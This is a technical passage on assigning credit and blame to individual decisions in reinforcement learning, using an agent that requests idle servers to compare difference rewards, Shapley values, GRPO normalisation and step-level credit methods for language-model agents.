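Replaying an episode without one acquisition shows how much that acquisition changed the return. If several acquisitions caused a penalty together, these changes may not add up to the penalty. Suppose a task worth 10 needs one server, and the agent requests two identical ones and leaves one idle. The episode returns 10 − λ, where λ is the penalty for the idle server. If the trainer removes either server and replays the episode, the agent uses the other and earns 10. The difference reward, which is the actual return minus the replay's return, is therefore −λ for each request. Together the requests receive −2λ, although the episode's penalty was only λ, and neither gets any credit for completing the task.

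If the trainer instead assigned the whole penalty λ to the request for the idle server, it would penalize only one of two requests that had the same effect. The servers are identical, and the agent may have used one of them only because it came first in a menu.

### Why the double charge is right for training

For training, −λ is the correct figure for each request taken alone. Given that the agent had the other server, it would have saved λ by not requesting this one. It could not have saved λ twice, though, because without any server it loses the 10. Policy gradients can cope with this because the signal changes as the policy does. If the agent requests the other server with probability p, then at λ = 1 the value of requesting this one is

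10 × (1 − p) − 1 × p = 10 − 11p

This is −1 if the agent always requests the other server, and it turns positive once p falls below 91%. If the two probabilities start out equal and training follows the average update exactly, both settle at 91%, giving an average return of 9.09. That balance is unstable, because if one request becomes slightly more common than the other, training widens the gap until the agent always requests one server and never the other, for a return of 10. An agent that makes its requests one after the other can also learn to skip the second when it already has the first.

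Fair division is a separate problem in which each decision is assigned a share of the actual return, and the shares must add up to 9. A reviewer reporting on a single episode may want these shares, as may a trainer redistributing rewards, since the redistributed rewards must add up to the original return.

### Resources that only work together

Difference rewards can also add up to more than the episode's return. Suppose a task needs both a server and its password, and the episode returns 10 when the agent requests both. If the trainer removes either request, the other resource goes unused and the episode returns −1. Each request therefore has a difference reward of 11, and the two add up to 22.

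When the agent has the other item, the correct signal for each request is again 11. If it requests the other item with probability p, the value of a request is 11p − (1 − p) = 12p − 1, which is negative when p is below about 8%. An agent that requests each item only 5% of the time therefore learns to request them even less, although the pair is worth 10.

### The Shapley value

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint outcome so that the shares always add up. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For acquisitions, the trainer adds the items one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each item changes the outcome when it arrives:

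φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(items before i, plus i) − v(items before i)]

Here φᵢ (phi) is the share of item i, and v is the return with a given set of items. With two identical servers, the first one added contributes 10 to the return and the second contributes −λ. Each server comes first in half of the orders, so its share is (10 − λ)/2, and the two shares add up to 10 − λ. With the server and its password, the first one added contributes −1 and the second contributes 11, so each has a share of 5.

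| At λ = 1 | Two identical servers | Server and its password |
|---|---|---|
| Return with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Return with one | 10 | −1 |
| Return with both | 9 | 10 |
| Difference reward of each | −1 | 11 |
| Shapley value of each | 4.5 | 5 |

The arbitrary rule gives 10 to the request for the server that was used and −1 to the other. If the agent chooses between the two identical servers at random, each request receives 4.5 on average over many episodes. The Shapley value also gives each request 4.5, but without varying between episodes.

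The trainer can also divide a penalty between different kinds of decision. The agent incurs a penalty for an idle server only if it both acquires the server and leaves it idle. Counting only the penalty, either decision alone gives 0 and both together give −λ, so each receives −λ/2. Half the penalty therefore falls on the decision not to use the server, which pushes the agent towards using it. Ordinary training also has this unwanted effect.

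The request's share shrinks further if the agent had many chances to use the server. Suppose the agent acquired the server at step 3 of a 200-step episode and could have used it at any of the next 197 steps. Any one of these 198 decisions could have prevented the penalty, so each receives −λ/198, or about −0.005 at λ = 1. This is close to what IRCR would assign, since it spreads the return evenly over all steps. If the trainer instead treats the later decisions as fixed and divides the penalty among acquisition decisions only, the request receives the whole −1.

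### Fair shares can be poor incentives

A positive share of 4.5 for each identical server looks reasonable in a report, but it would mislead an agent that learned from it directly. Suppose the trainer updates each request with its own Shapley value and gives a decision not to request a server a value of zero. If the agent requests the other server with probability p, a request then appears to be worth

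10 × (1 − p) + 4.5 × p = 10 − 5.5p

This is positive for every p, so the agent learns to request both servers every time and gets a return of 9 instead of 10. The share in an episode with both servers turns negative only if λ exceeds 10, the value of the rescued task.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that this conflict is general. They study how to blame the members of a team for falling short of the best possible return, and show that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

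- The blame adds up to the team's actual shortfall.
- Agents that contribute equally receive equal blame.
- An agent that makes no difference receives none.
- An agent's blame never rises when it switches to a policy that is better for the team.

The Shapley value meets the first three, and blame by marginal contribution, which is close to a difference reward, meets the last three. In one of their simulations, an agent could override another agent's moves at some loss of reward, and the researchers varied how accurately it predicted those moves. Its decisions were best when its prediction was correct. Its blame was also lowest then under marginal contribution, but not under the Shapley value.

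A second simulation resembles the two pairs of resources. Four agents all chose the upper level of a graph, and the team lost a point at each step unless at least m of them chose the lower level. With m = 1, any one agent could have prevented the loss, so marginal contribution assigned the full loss to each of the four, which added up to four times the actual loss. With m = 2, it assigned none of the loss to anyone, because no single agent could have prevented it. The Shapley values always added up to the actual loss.

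Economists have studied a related conflict in payments for joint work. According to *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014), marginal-contribution payments always allow a stable outcome, in which nobody gains by changing their own choice, but the payments don't add up to the value produced. Shapley-type payments do add up and are also stable in the games it covers. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) found in *Compensation Design* that when a platform divides a fixed budget among contributors whose costs it doesn't know, Shapley payments may leave no stable outcome, whereas marginal-contribution payments always allow one if no single cost reaches the budget. Both rules still secure roughly half of the best possible value or more if contributors learn by trial and error and each cost is small compared with the budget. Those guarantees assume diminishing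 returns, which fits identical servers but not a server and the password needed to use it.

### Counterfactual Shapley credit assignment

Shapley values have been used for longer to train teams of agents. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses them to divide credit within a team, and *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) does so for language models that use tools. Li and colleagues instead divide the return of one episode among a single agent's actions.

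Their method comes from research on explaining individual events. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of grass that is wet from both rain and a sprinkler. Removing either one would leave the grass wet, so a test that changes one cause at a time finds no cause. The same problem arises with the rescued task when the agent holds two identical servers. To detect such causes, the trainer has to remove several at once.

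Li and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. The agent completes an episode, and the trainer records every situation, action and reward.
2. The trainer picks a subset of the steps and replays the episode in a simulator. At those steps, a reference policy chooses the action instead.
3. At the other steps, the agent repeats its recorded action if the situation matches the recording. Otherwise it chooses again from its own policy.
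4. The trainer subtracts the return of the replay from the actual return. This difference is the joint contribution of the replaced actions.
5. Each action's credit is its Shapley value, computed from the contributions of all the subsets.

The credits add up to the actual return minus the return of a replay in which the reference policy makes every decision. Li and colleagues argue that the credits satisfy four criteria:

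- An action that could not have affected the outcome receives zero credit.
- An action that did affect the outcome receives some credit or blame.
- Between two actions with the same effect, the one that the reference policy would have been less likely to take receives more credit.
- With the same reference policy, an action with a larger effect receives more credit.

Lee and colleagues guarantee the second criterion only for almost all possible environments, because an action's effects in different subsets can cancel out. For example, at λ = 10, each of the two identical servers has a Shapley value of (10 − 10)/2 = 0, although removing either one would have raised the return by 10.

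### The cost of the replays

An episode of T steps has 2ᵀ subsets of actions, so an exact calculation for 200 steps is infeasible. Li and colleagues therefore sample subsets at random, choosing very small and very large ones more often because these have the greatest weight in the Shapley formula. They then reweight the results to correct for the sampling. A single replay updates the credit of every action, because each action was either replaced or kept. The trainer can also cut replays short with a learned value estimate, which reduces variance but adds bias if the estimate is wrong.

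With M replays per episode, the method uses (1 + M) times as many simulated steps as ordinary training. For idle resources, the trainer could reduce the number of subsets by replacing only acquisition decisions. Ten requests have 1,024 subsets, which is few enough for an exact calculation in an occasional audit but far too many to replay in every training episode.

### The experiments

Li and colleagues combined their credits with PPO and with a memory of past episodes that favours those containing actions with large credits. On SkillLuck, the 100-step test described earlier, their method outperformed the others only when rewards were noisy. Without noise it fell slightly short of the best, which they attribute to estimating credit from a single replay per episode. With noise, PPO and REINFORCE both failed, and their method needed at most a quarter as many episodes as the remaining methods.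 Counting the replays, it needed roughly half as many simulated steps.

Another of their tests is closer to an early request with a late penalty. The first of 100 actions decides whether the final reward averages 1 or 0, and every reward has noise with a standard deviation of 10. In 1,000 runs, their method always learned the right first action, while REINFORCE learned it in about 58% of runs and PPO in about 5%.

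The Combinatorial Lock tests long chains of decisions. The agent earns the full reward only by choosing the correct action at every step, and at any step it can take a shortcut that ends the episode for about half the reward. Li and colleagues varied the chain from 5 to 25 steps, with 20 runs per length and 16 replays per episode, and gave every method one recorded success to start from. The performance of all the existing methods had collapsed by 15 steps. Only the new method still worked well beyond 10 steps, and the number of episodes it needed stayed roughly constant as the chain grew.

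The method became less reliable on the longest chains, because a replay with many random replacements almost never keeps the whole chain intact. If an untrained agent replaces 12 of its actions by coin toss, all 12 remain correct in only one of 4,096 replays on average. A task that needs many resources together could have the same problem. The method also needed the special memory of past episodes to succeed. It took fewer episodes, but its 16 replays added enough simulated steps that it had no advantage in the total.

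In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes 13 steps. The researchers calculated the credits for a perfect episode without training an agent for this test, using 4,096 sampled subsets and 20 runs. Picking up the key at step 3 earned about as much credit as opening the door at step 8, although it brought no immediate reward. One would expect this for complementary decisions, since neither is useful without the other. None of these tests included a key that the agent never used, or a penalty for one.

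### A reference that also hoards

DoorKey also shows how strongly the credits depend on the reference policy. When the reference acted at random, nearly all 13 steps earned similar credit, because a random agent would probably have got any of them wrong. Li and colleagues then used a reference that walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls. The steps after the door earned almost nothing, because this reference would have taken them anyway. The credit went to picking up the key, opening the door, and the earlier moves that the reference would have got wrong.

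The same dependence can leave habitual hoarding with little blame. Suppose the agent requests one server the task doesn't need, and the penalty is 1. If the reference requests the server with probability r, its average return is −r, so the request receives a credit of −1 − (−r) = −(1 − r). An agent that makes no request receives +r.

| How often the reference requests the server | Credit for an idle request | Credit for no request | Difference |
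|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| 90% | −0.1 | +0.9 | −1 |
| Always | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The idle request looks blameless when compared with a reference that always requests the server. Li and colleagues used the agent's own current policy as the reference throughout training, so an agent would receive less blame for each idle server as it hoarded more. A reviewer who read only the credits could conclude that the problem was going away. This drop in blame follows from the third criterion. Lee and colleagues base their version of that criterion on Daniel Kahneman's observation that people prefer to explain events by their abnormal causes, and hoarding is normal for an agent that always hoards.

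The last column shows that the objection does not hold for training. Whatever the reference does, the credit for a request is 1 lower than the credit for no request, so the average change in the request logit is −p(1 − p) in every row. A hoarding reference raises the credit for both choices by the same amount, as a baseline would.

### What the unchanged gradient assumes

Li and colleagues generalise this to whole episodes, where the credits add up to the actual return minus the reference return. The reference return is independent of the action the agent chose, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, and training still favours the same best policy.

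That argument holds for an episode's total credit. If the trainer multiplies every action's ∇ log π by this total, the reference doesn't affect the average direction of learning. The Shapley division doesn't affect it either, because every action is updated with the same sum. Li and colleagues state the result for updates that use each action's own credit, but their proof doesn't establish it for those updates.

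In the example with two identical servers, if the agent always requests the second server, requesting the first is worth −1. The table shows how much more credit requesting the first server receives than not requesting it, using only that decision's own Shapley value.

| How often the reference requests each server | Apparent value of the first request |
|---|---|
| Never | +4.5 |
| 50% | +1.75 |
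| Always, like the agent | −1 |

The agent learns to keep both servers if its decisions are judged against the strictest reference policy, but it gets the correct signal from a reference policy that hoards as the agent does. When the reference is the agent's own policy, individual credits give the correct average gradient as long as no decision changes the situation in which the agent makes a later one.

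A request changes later situations because it determines whether the agent has a server to use. Considering only the penalty, suppose the agent requests a server half the time and uses it 20% of the time. With the agent's own policy as the reference, the request's credit gives the correct average update for the request, but the use decision's credit gives only 75% of the correct update for that decision. The missing quarter is in the request's credit. In training, Li and colleagues combine the credits from each step onwards, which also leaves out that quarter. This omission may help with idle penalties, because it weakens the push towards pointless use.

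The trainer also has to hold the reference fixed while computing each update. If the reference is the agent's own policy, the actual return and the reference return have the same average, so the total credit averages zero for every policy. Li and colleagues note this for the best policy, but it is also true of an agent that hoards everything. Total credit can therefore guide an update, but comparing agents requires the ordinary return or a single reference policy for all of them.

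Finally, the method assumes, as Look Back does, that the luck at each step is independent of the luck at other steps, so it also has trouble when a hidden need for the server exists from the start of the task. The procedure as written reuses recorded luck only where both the situation and the action match the recording. If the situation includes the agent's holdings, a replay without the idle server never matches the recording again, so an unrelated reward of 40 or nothing is drawn again and doesn't cancel. A trainer with a simulator can avoid this by keeping outside events the same in every replay, even after the agent's holdings differ.

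## How is blame assigned in language-model agents?

Most training of language-model agents does not divide the return among decisions at all. The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The trainer runs the agent several times on the same task, often eight times, and compares the attempts:

advantage of an attempt = (its return − the group's average return) / the group's standard deviation

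Every turn of the attempt receives this one score. The group's average score replaces a learned baseline, so training doesn't require a second network that might be as large as the agent.

As under REINFORCE, the penalty for an idle server also falls on harmless turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns per episode, so about 63 other turns would share the blame for one request. Comparing a group of attempts at the same task removes some of this error. If all eight attempts in a group open the same file, their scores for opening it add up to zero. The error remains for choices that only the penalised attempt made. If only that attempt found a good repair at turn 40, training makes the repair less likely because of a server requested at turn 3. These errors cancel out only over many groups.

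The shared baseline also gets worse as episodes get longer. In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that GRPO compares every turn with the agent's expected reward at the start. After a successful search, an agent is much more likely to answer correctly than it was at the start. In their search experiment, this mismatch could become severe as they allowed more turns. In extreme cases, a fixed baseline can produce more variance than no baseline.

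### What dividing by the spread does to a penalty

Suppose all eight attempts succeed and earn 10, but one leaves a server idle and earns 10 − λ. The group's average is 10 − λ/8, so the penalised attempt is 7λ/8 below it and each of the others is λ/8 above it. The standard deviation is √7 × λ/8, and λ cancels:

- the penalised attempt: −(7λ/8) / (√7 × λ/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65
- each of the others: +1/√7 ≈ +0.38

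A penalty of 0.01 has the same effect as a penalty of 5, so the designer can no longer weaken the penalty by choosing a small λ.

The weight of the penalty depends on how the other attempts went. If four attempts earn 10, four earn nothing, and one of the successful ones also has a penalty of 1, the standard deviation is about 4.9, and the penalty lowers that attempt's score by only 0.20 compared with the other successes. In the group where everyone succeeded, the difference was 3.02, about 15 times as much, so the penalty is strongest on tasks the agent has already mastered.

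Division can reverse what the agent learns. In the running example, suppose a server is needed in either all attempts at a task or none, and the return depends only on this need and whether the agent requests the server. A request then earns 10 if the task needs the server and −1 if it doesn't, while making no request earns 0. The table shows the average change in the request logit x when half the attempts request the server.

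| | Task needs the server (20%) | Task does not need it (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group's average | +2.5 | −0.25 | +0.30 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.30 |

Division makes a rescue worth 10 count as much as a penalty of 1. Training then makes the request more likely only if more than half of all tasks need the server, whatever the values of B and λ, while the correct threshold is 9%. This reversal happens only when little else varies within each group. If the rest of the task adds a standard deviation of more than about 2.1 to the returns within each group, both kinds of group have similar spreads and the average change is positive again.

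The trainer can leave out the division. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of GRPO that only subtracts the average. In the first example, the penalised attempt would then score −0.875λ, which depends on λ again. Every turn in the attempt would still get that same score.

### HCAPO

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds a separate score for each step. Its method, HCAPO, uses the agent's own model as the judge:

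1. After a successful attempt, the trainer shows the model each earlier situation together with the successful outcome.
2. The trainer reads off the probability that the model now gives to the action it took.
3. Dividing this by the average of the same probabilities over the whole attempt gives a ratio, which the trainer keeps within fixed limits.
4. The ratio times the return, normalised within the group, is the step's score. The trainer adds it to the GRPO score.

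The model doesn't have to write any new text for this, so the extra work takes only 8.3% of training time.

The researchers tested HCAPO in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average success over three runs rose from 66.1% under GRPO to 73.8% in WebShop, and from 77.6% to 91.4% in ALFWorld. The GRPO figures come from an earlier paper that used the same settings. That paper's method, GiGPO, compares actions that different attempts took in the same situation, without using a model to assess them in hindsight. GiGPO reached 72.8% in WebShop and 90.8% in ALFWorld, so other kinds of step-level credit seem able to produce most of HCAPO's gain. *SHADOW* (Liu, Lu and Yang, 2026) also groups similar situations, but avoids comparing those that develop differently. It reports gains in ALFWorld of 9.4% and 7.6% for two model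 sizes.

HCAPO also took fewer steps than GRPO in WebShop, averaging about 5.8 per attempt against 7.8, although the reward did not penalize steps. This is encouraging for a penalty on waste, but the saved steps were shopping actions, and requesting a spare server takes only one step.

The hindsight ratio of Harutyunyan and colleagues divides an action's probability given the outcome, its hindsight probability, by its probability without that knowledge. HCAPO instead divides the hindsight probability by the average for all steps in the attempt. Suppose an attempt has two steps, a routine one and a server request. Knowing the outcome leaves the routine step's probability at 99% but raises the request's from 50% to 80%. The original ratios are 1 for the routine step and 1.6 for the request, so the request deserves more credit. The average hindsight probability is 89.5%, so HCAPO's ratios are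 1.11 for the routine step and 0.89 for the request.

HCAPO's "do-no-harm" rule sets negative step scores to zero in successful attempts. So if the task succeeds, a request for a server that then sits idle cannot be blamed more than any other turn.

A trainer could drop that rule and tell the model that the server stayed idle, but this would blame the wrong steps. An idle server proves that the agent requested one, so the true hindsight probability of the request is 1. A model told in advance that the server will be useless will probably give the request a low probability. Suppose it gives the request 10% and each of nine useful steps 80%. The average is 73%, so the ratios are 0.14 for the request and 1.10 for each useful step. With a penalty of −1, each useful step then receives eight times as much blame as the request. The error arises because the prompt reveals what the agent should have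 done, while the formula needs the probability of what it did. The two are often similar for successful attempts but nearly opposite for mistakes.

### Hindsight Policy Optimization

Language models can phrase the same action in countless ways, so a trainer rarely sees exactly the same action twice. Jiang and colleagues' method, Hindsight Policy Optimization, pools actions with similar meanings. A small embedding model turns each situation and action into a point in space, with similar meanings close together. The trainer then looks for the scoring function v that best separates the steps of successful attempts from all steps:

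maximise: average of v over successful attempts − average of v over all attempts

The scores of two points may differ by no more than the distance between the points. The largest gap this rule allows between the average scores of two distributions is the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart the distributions are. Each step's credit is its normalised score v, which the trainer blends with the GRPO score.

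Jiang and colleagues prove that the variance of v is at most D²/4, where D is the largest distance between any two points. The variance of the exact hindsight ratio has no such limit. However, their method introduces some bias, because similar actions must receive similar scores even if their true values differ. For example, two server requests may have almost the same wording although only one of the tasks needs a server.

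They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions using a search engine. The table gives average accuracy on seven question sets, over three runs. The offline version takes its successful attempts from a fixed collection, while the online version takes them from the current round of training.

| Model | PPO | GRPO | Online version | Offline version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 34.6% | 34.7% | 37.5% | 39.2% |
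| 7 billion | 40.5% | 39.5% | 44.1% | 43.9% |

On TextCraft, another task with many steps, the larger model succeeded in 93% of cases with either version, compared with 87% under GRPO. The extra calculation added about 0.8% to the training time. The smaller model did only slightly worse when it was trained on step scores alone, without the outcome score.

The main version assumes that each attempt either succeeds or fails, which leaves no way to weigh a penalty against a reward. In the running example at p = 0.5, suppose the agent solves every task except those that need a server it didn't request. It then solves 90% of tasks. Requests appear in 56% of the solved tasks but only 50% of all attempts, so requesting looks like a sign of success. If the trainer counts an attempt as successful only when the task was solved and no server was idle, requests appear in 20% of successes, and requesting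 looks like a sign of failure. Neither the 56% nor the 20% depends on λ. An idle penalty would require the version for graded rewards, which Jiang and colleagues also define.

### CriticSearch

In *CriticSearch*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a separate model, a critic, to assign blame. Their agent answers questions that require several searches. After each attempt, the critic reads the whole transcript and the correct answer, then labels every search good or bad. The critic's weights stay fixed during training. If it labels k searches good, each of them receives 1/k and bad searches receive 0, so the agent cannot raise its total credit from the critic by adding more good searches. The final score is 25% critic and 75% GRPO.

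The critic raised the average share of exactly correct answers on four question sets from 31.0% to 34.3% for a 3-billion-parameter agent, and from 35.3% to 38.4% for a 7-billion-parameter agent. Training collapsed after about 400 steps without the critic but continued to improve with it.

The researchers compared the labels with human labels on 20 attempts. The best critic, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the human labels about 80% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter critic, one of those used in training, did about as well as estimates from repeated continuations. Giving every search the attempt's final score produced the least agreement. The sample is small, and people who read a finished transcript also know how it ended.

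### CCPO and C3

When several models work as a team, a trainer can also test what one of them contributed. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. Their method, CCPO, gives the Thinker a difference reward by having the Solver also answer alone:

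Thinker's credit = reward of the team − reward of the Solver alone

If the Solver would have succeeded without the Thinker, the Thinker gets no credit. The Solver has no equivalent test, because without the Solver there would be no answer.

CCPO beat a shared reward for all four base models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On the smaller AMC23 set, three models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5. CCPO needed extra runs, so the added computation may explain some of the gains.

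*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) objects that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, when the trainer wants the value of a particular message. This mismatch matters if the trainer compares credits between agents. It does not bias the average gradient for an agent's own messages, for the same reason that difference rewards do not.

Chen and colleagues' method, C3, keeps the agent but replaces its message. The trainer returns to the point just before the message, has the agent write several alternatives, and has the rest of the team finish the task from each. As in RLOO and Look Back, the baseline for each alternative is the average reward of the others.

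With four continuations, C3's ranking of alternatives had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh continuations of each, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic network trained on the same data reached only 0.29, and four times as much data did not close the gap. Over five runs, a two-agent team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of MATH500, compared with 74.5% for a GRPO-style shared score and 69.3% for a learned critic.

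C3 is exact only if the log captures everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool side effects and stored memory. It can also be too noisy to detect a small effect. With n alternatives and B continuations in total at one decision, the variance of each credit is

σ² × n² / (B × (n − 1))

where σ is the standard deviation of the return after a given alternative. For the server request with an unrelated reward of 40 or nothing, σ is about 20. Four alternatives with four continuations each would estimate an advantage of 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 11.5. Chen and colleagues saw how this can look in practice. At the first step of a ten-agent chain, two halves of the same data produced almost unrelated rankings, with a correlation of 0.01, mainly because the first message made little difference to the result. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) reduces this kind of noise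 by giving both branches the same luck.

### Training that charges for needless tool calls

The existing methods most similar to the idle penalty are for agents that search too much or call too many tools. Most of them penalise each call whether or not its result is used. *Learning When Not to Act* describes one such method, OTC, which penalises excessive calls and reduces their number while keeping performance competitive. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) is more lenient and allows some extra calls. If a reference solution uses four calls, the agent can make six without penalty. Under that rule, an agent would often not be penalised for a spare server that stayed idle.

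*SAAS* (2026) sets the allowance by comparing attempts. If the question can be answered without searching, it penalizes every search. Otherwise, it penalizes only searches beyond the fewest that any correct attempt used. It doesn't penalize searches when the answer is wrong, so the agent gains nothing by giving up early. In the running example, the agent uses the server exactly when the task needs it, so this rule would penalize the same servers as the idle penalty, at least in successful episodes.

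The comparison can make a sensible precaution look wasteful. Suppose four of eight attempts verify their answer with a second search and four do not, and an unverified answer is right 60% of the time. There is a 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97% chance that at least one unverified attempt is right, which sets the allowance at a single search and penalizes the careful attempts for their second. In effect, this is a fixed penalty for checking, which remains worthwhile only if the gain in accuracy exceeds the penalty.

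Other methods check what a search returned. *StepSearch* (2025) penalizes a search by the share of retrieved documents the agent has already seen, so if two of three documents are old, the penalty is 2/3. *LeTS* (2025) also discourages repeated retrieval, and it reduced the average number of searches from 3.01 to 2.08 (31%) while maintaining strong overall performance. *HiPRAG* (2025) has the model answer a search step again and compares the two answers to detect unnecessary searches. These rules catch redundant searches, but they would miss a search that found new documents the agent then ignored.

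*Search-G1* (2026) comes closest to judging by use. For a correct answer that involved searching, it multiplies two scores:

bonus = reliance on the evidence × need for the evidence

Reliance is high if the answer is sensitive to the retrieved documents, and need is high if the model could not have answered without them. The bonus is the product of the two, so a reliance of 0.9 and a need of 0.2 give only 0.18. This would also help against pointless logins, since using a server for something the task didn't require would bring only a small bonus. But an agent that searches once and doesn't use the results loses only the bonus. The only explicit penalty applies when the agent searches more than once, and it is the same for two searches as for four.

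Whether an agent relied on a resource is a stricter test of use than whether the resource appears in a log. One way to measure reliance comes from *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026), which hides parts of a model's reasoning and measures how much the probability of its answer falls. The paper uses this measure to give important words more credit in arithmetic problems. A trainer could similarly hide a tool's output to test whether the agent relied on it, but this would work only for resources that leave their results in the transcript.

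### When the judge knows how the episode ended

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests models for this bias by asking what independent evaluators would estimate for some quantity. In one condition, the model is also told the true value, which the evaluators do not know. The model shows the bias if its answer moves towards that value. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) compares forecasts with judgments made after the outcome, with and without an instruction to ignore the outcome. It also cites experiments in which knowing the outcome shifted models' judgments of clinical timelines. These tests do not involve agents acquiring resources, so the size of the bias in that setting is unknown.

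Its effect on training depends on what the judge reports. Suppose a judge estimates how likely each server request was to prove useful. A judge with only the information the agent had would estimate 20% every time. A judge who knows the outcome might estimate 5% for idle servers and 80% for used ones. The table converts these estimates to scores with the formula from the MONA example, 11q̂ − 1, and adds a judge who only answers good (+1) or bad (−1).

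| Judge | Server idle (80%) | Server used (20%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the outcome | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Knows it and estimates a probability | −0.45 | +7.8 | +1.2 |
| Knows it and gives a verdict | −1 | +1 | −0.6 |

The second judge scores every request wrongly, but its scores are right on average because its estimates still average 20%. The third judge trains the agent not to request a server that is worth having, because its verdicts give equal weight to a rescue worth 10 and a penalty of 1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation caused the same error. If the trainer consults the judge only after a penalty, even the second judge evaluates only requests whose servers sat idle, and it scores each one at −0.45.

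When Zhang and colleagues withheld the correct answer from their critic, however, its labels agreed less with people's, and the 7-billion-parameter agent's average score fell from 38.4% to 36.6%. Knowing the answer helps a critic recognise which search found it, but the later transcript is a distraction when the critic is judging whether a search was reasonable at the time the agent made it. The judge in *Spurious Tool Use* sees only the question, the tool and the input to the tool, so the result of the call cannot influence its decision. For an idle server, a program can check the full log to see whether the agent used it, and a judge who sees the log only up to the request can assess whether the request was sensible.

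Even an unbiased judge may lack the information needed to assign blame. *From Reasoning to Agentic* proves that a transcript may not reveal whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose an agent requests a server only in tasks with some hidden feature, and every episode succeeds. Those tasks might have failed without the server, or the server might have made no difference there but would have made all the other tasks fail. The transcripts would be identical in both cases.

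### Checking judges against reruns

PROVER, a method from Jung and colleagues, uses a judge only to choose which turns to test. The judge compares a successful attempt with failed ones and picks up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference. The trainer then restores the situation before and after those turns and runs the agent eight times from each point. If the success rate is higher from the later point, the chosen turns receive the difference as extra credit.

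In question answering with search, the reruns showed a benefit for between 58.5% and 72.4% of the segments proposed by four different judges, compared with 19.5% of randomly chosen segments. Some of these benefits were probably luck. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time from both points, eight runs from each will still show an improvement about 39% of the time.

A direct comparison of PROVER with CriticSearch used the same model as judge. The table shows average scores on ALFWorld, WebShop and the search task.

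| Agent | GRPO | CriticSearch | PROVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 54.1% | 54.3% | 59.4% |
| 4 billion parameters | 60.1% | 62.3% | 64.4% |

Reruns helped more than the judge's labels at both agent sizes. With the larger agent, PROVER generated only 2% to 17% more text than GRPO, because it checks one short segment per group. A stronger judge did not produce a better agent. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) also compares step-level credit signals with reruns in ALFWorld, and warns against overinterpreting scores for single steps.

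However, if reruns show that a request lowered the expected return, PROVER ignores that result and gives the request only the score of the whole attempt. CriticSearch gives bad searches zero, and HCAPO drops negative step scores in successful attempts. None of the three can penalize one wasteful request in an attempt that otherwise went well, although all of them can give a single step extra credit. They would have to allow negative step scores to assign an idle penalty to the right turn.

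Reruns can also have the same hindsight problem as the judge. If the task itself determines whether a server is needed, then the server sits idle in all eight reruns of a task that doesn't need one, and the request always looks like a mistake. To judge whether the request was sensible, the trainer has to average over many tasks that looked the same to the agent when it made the request.
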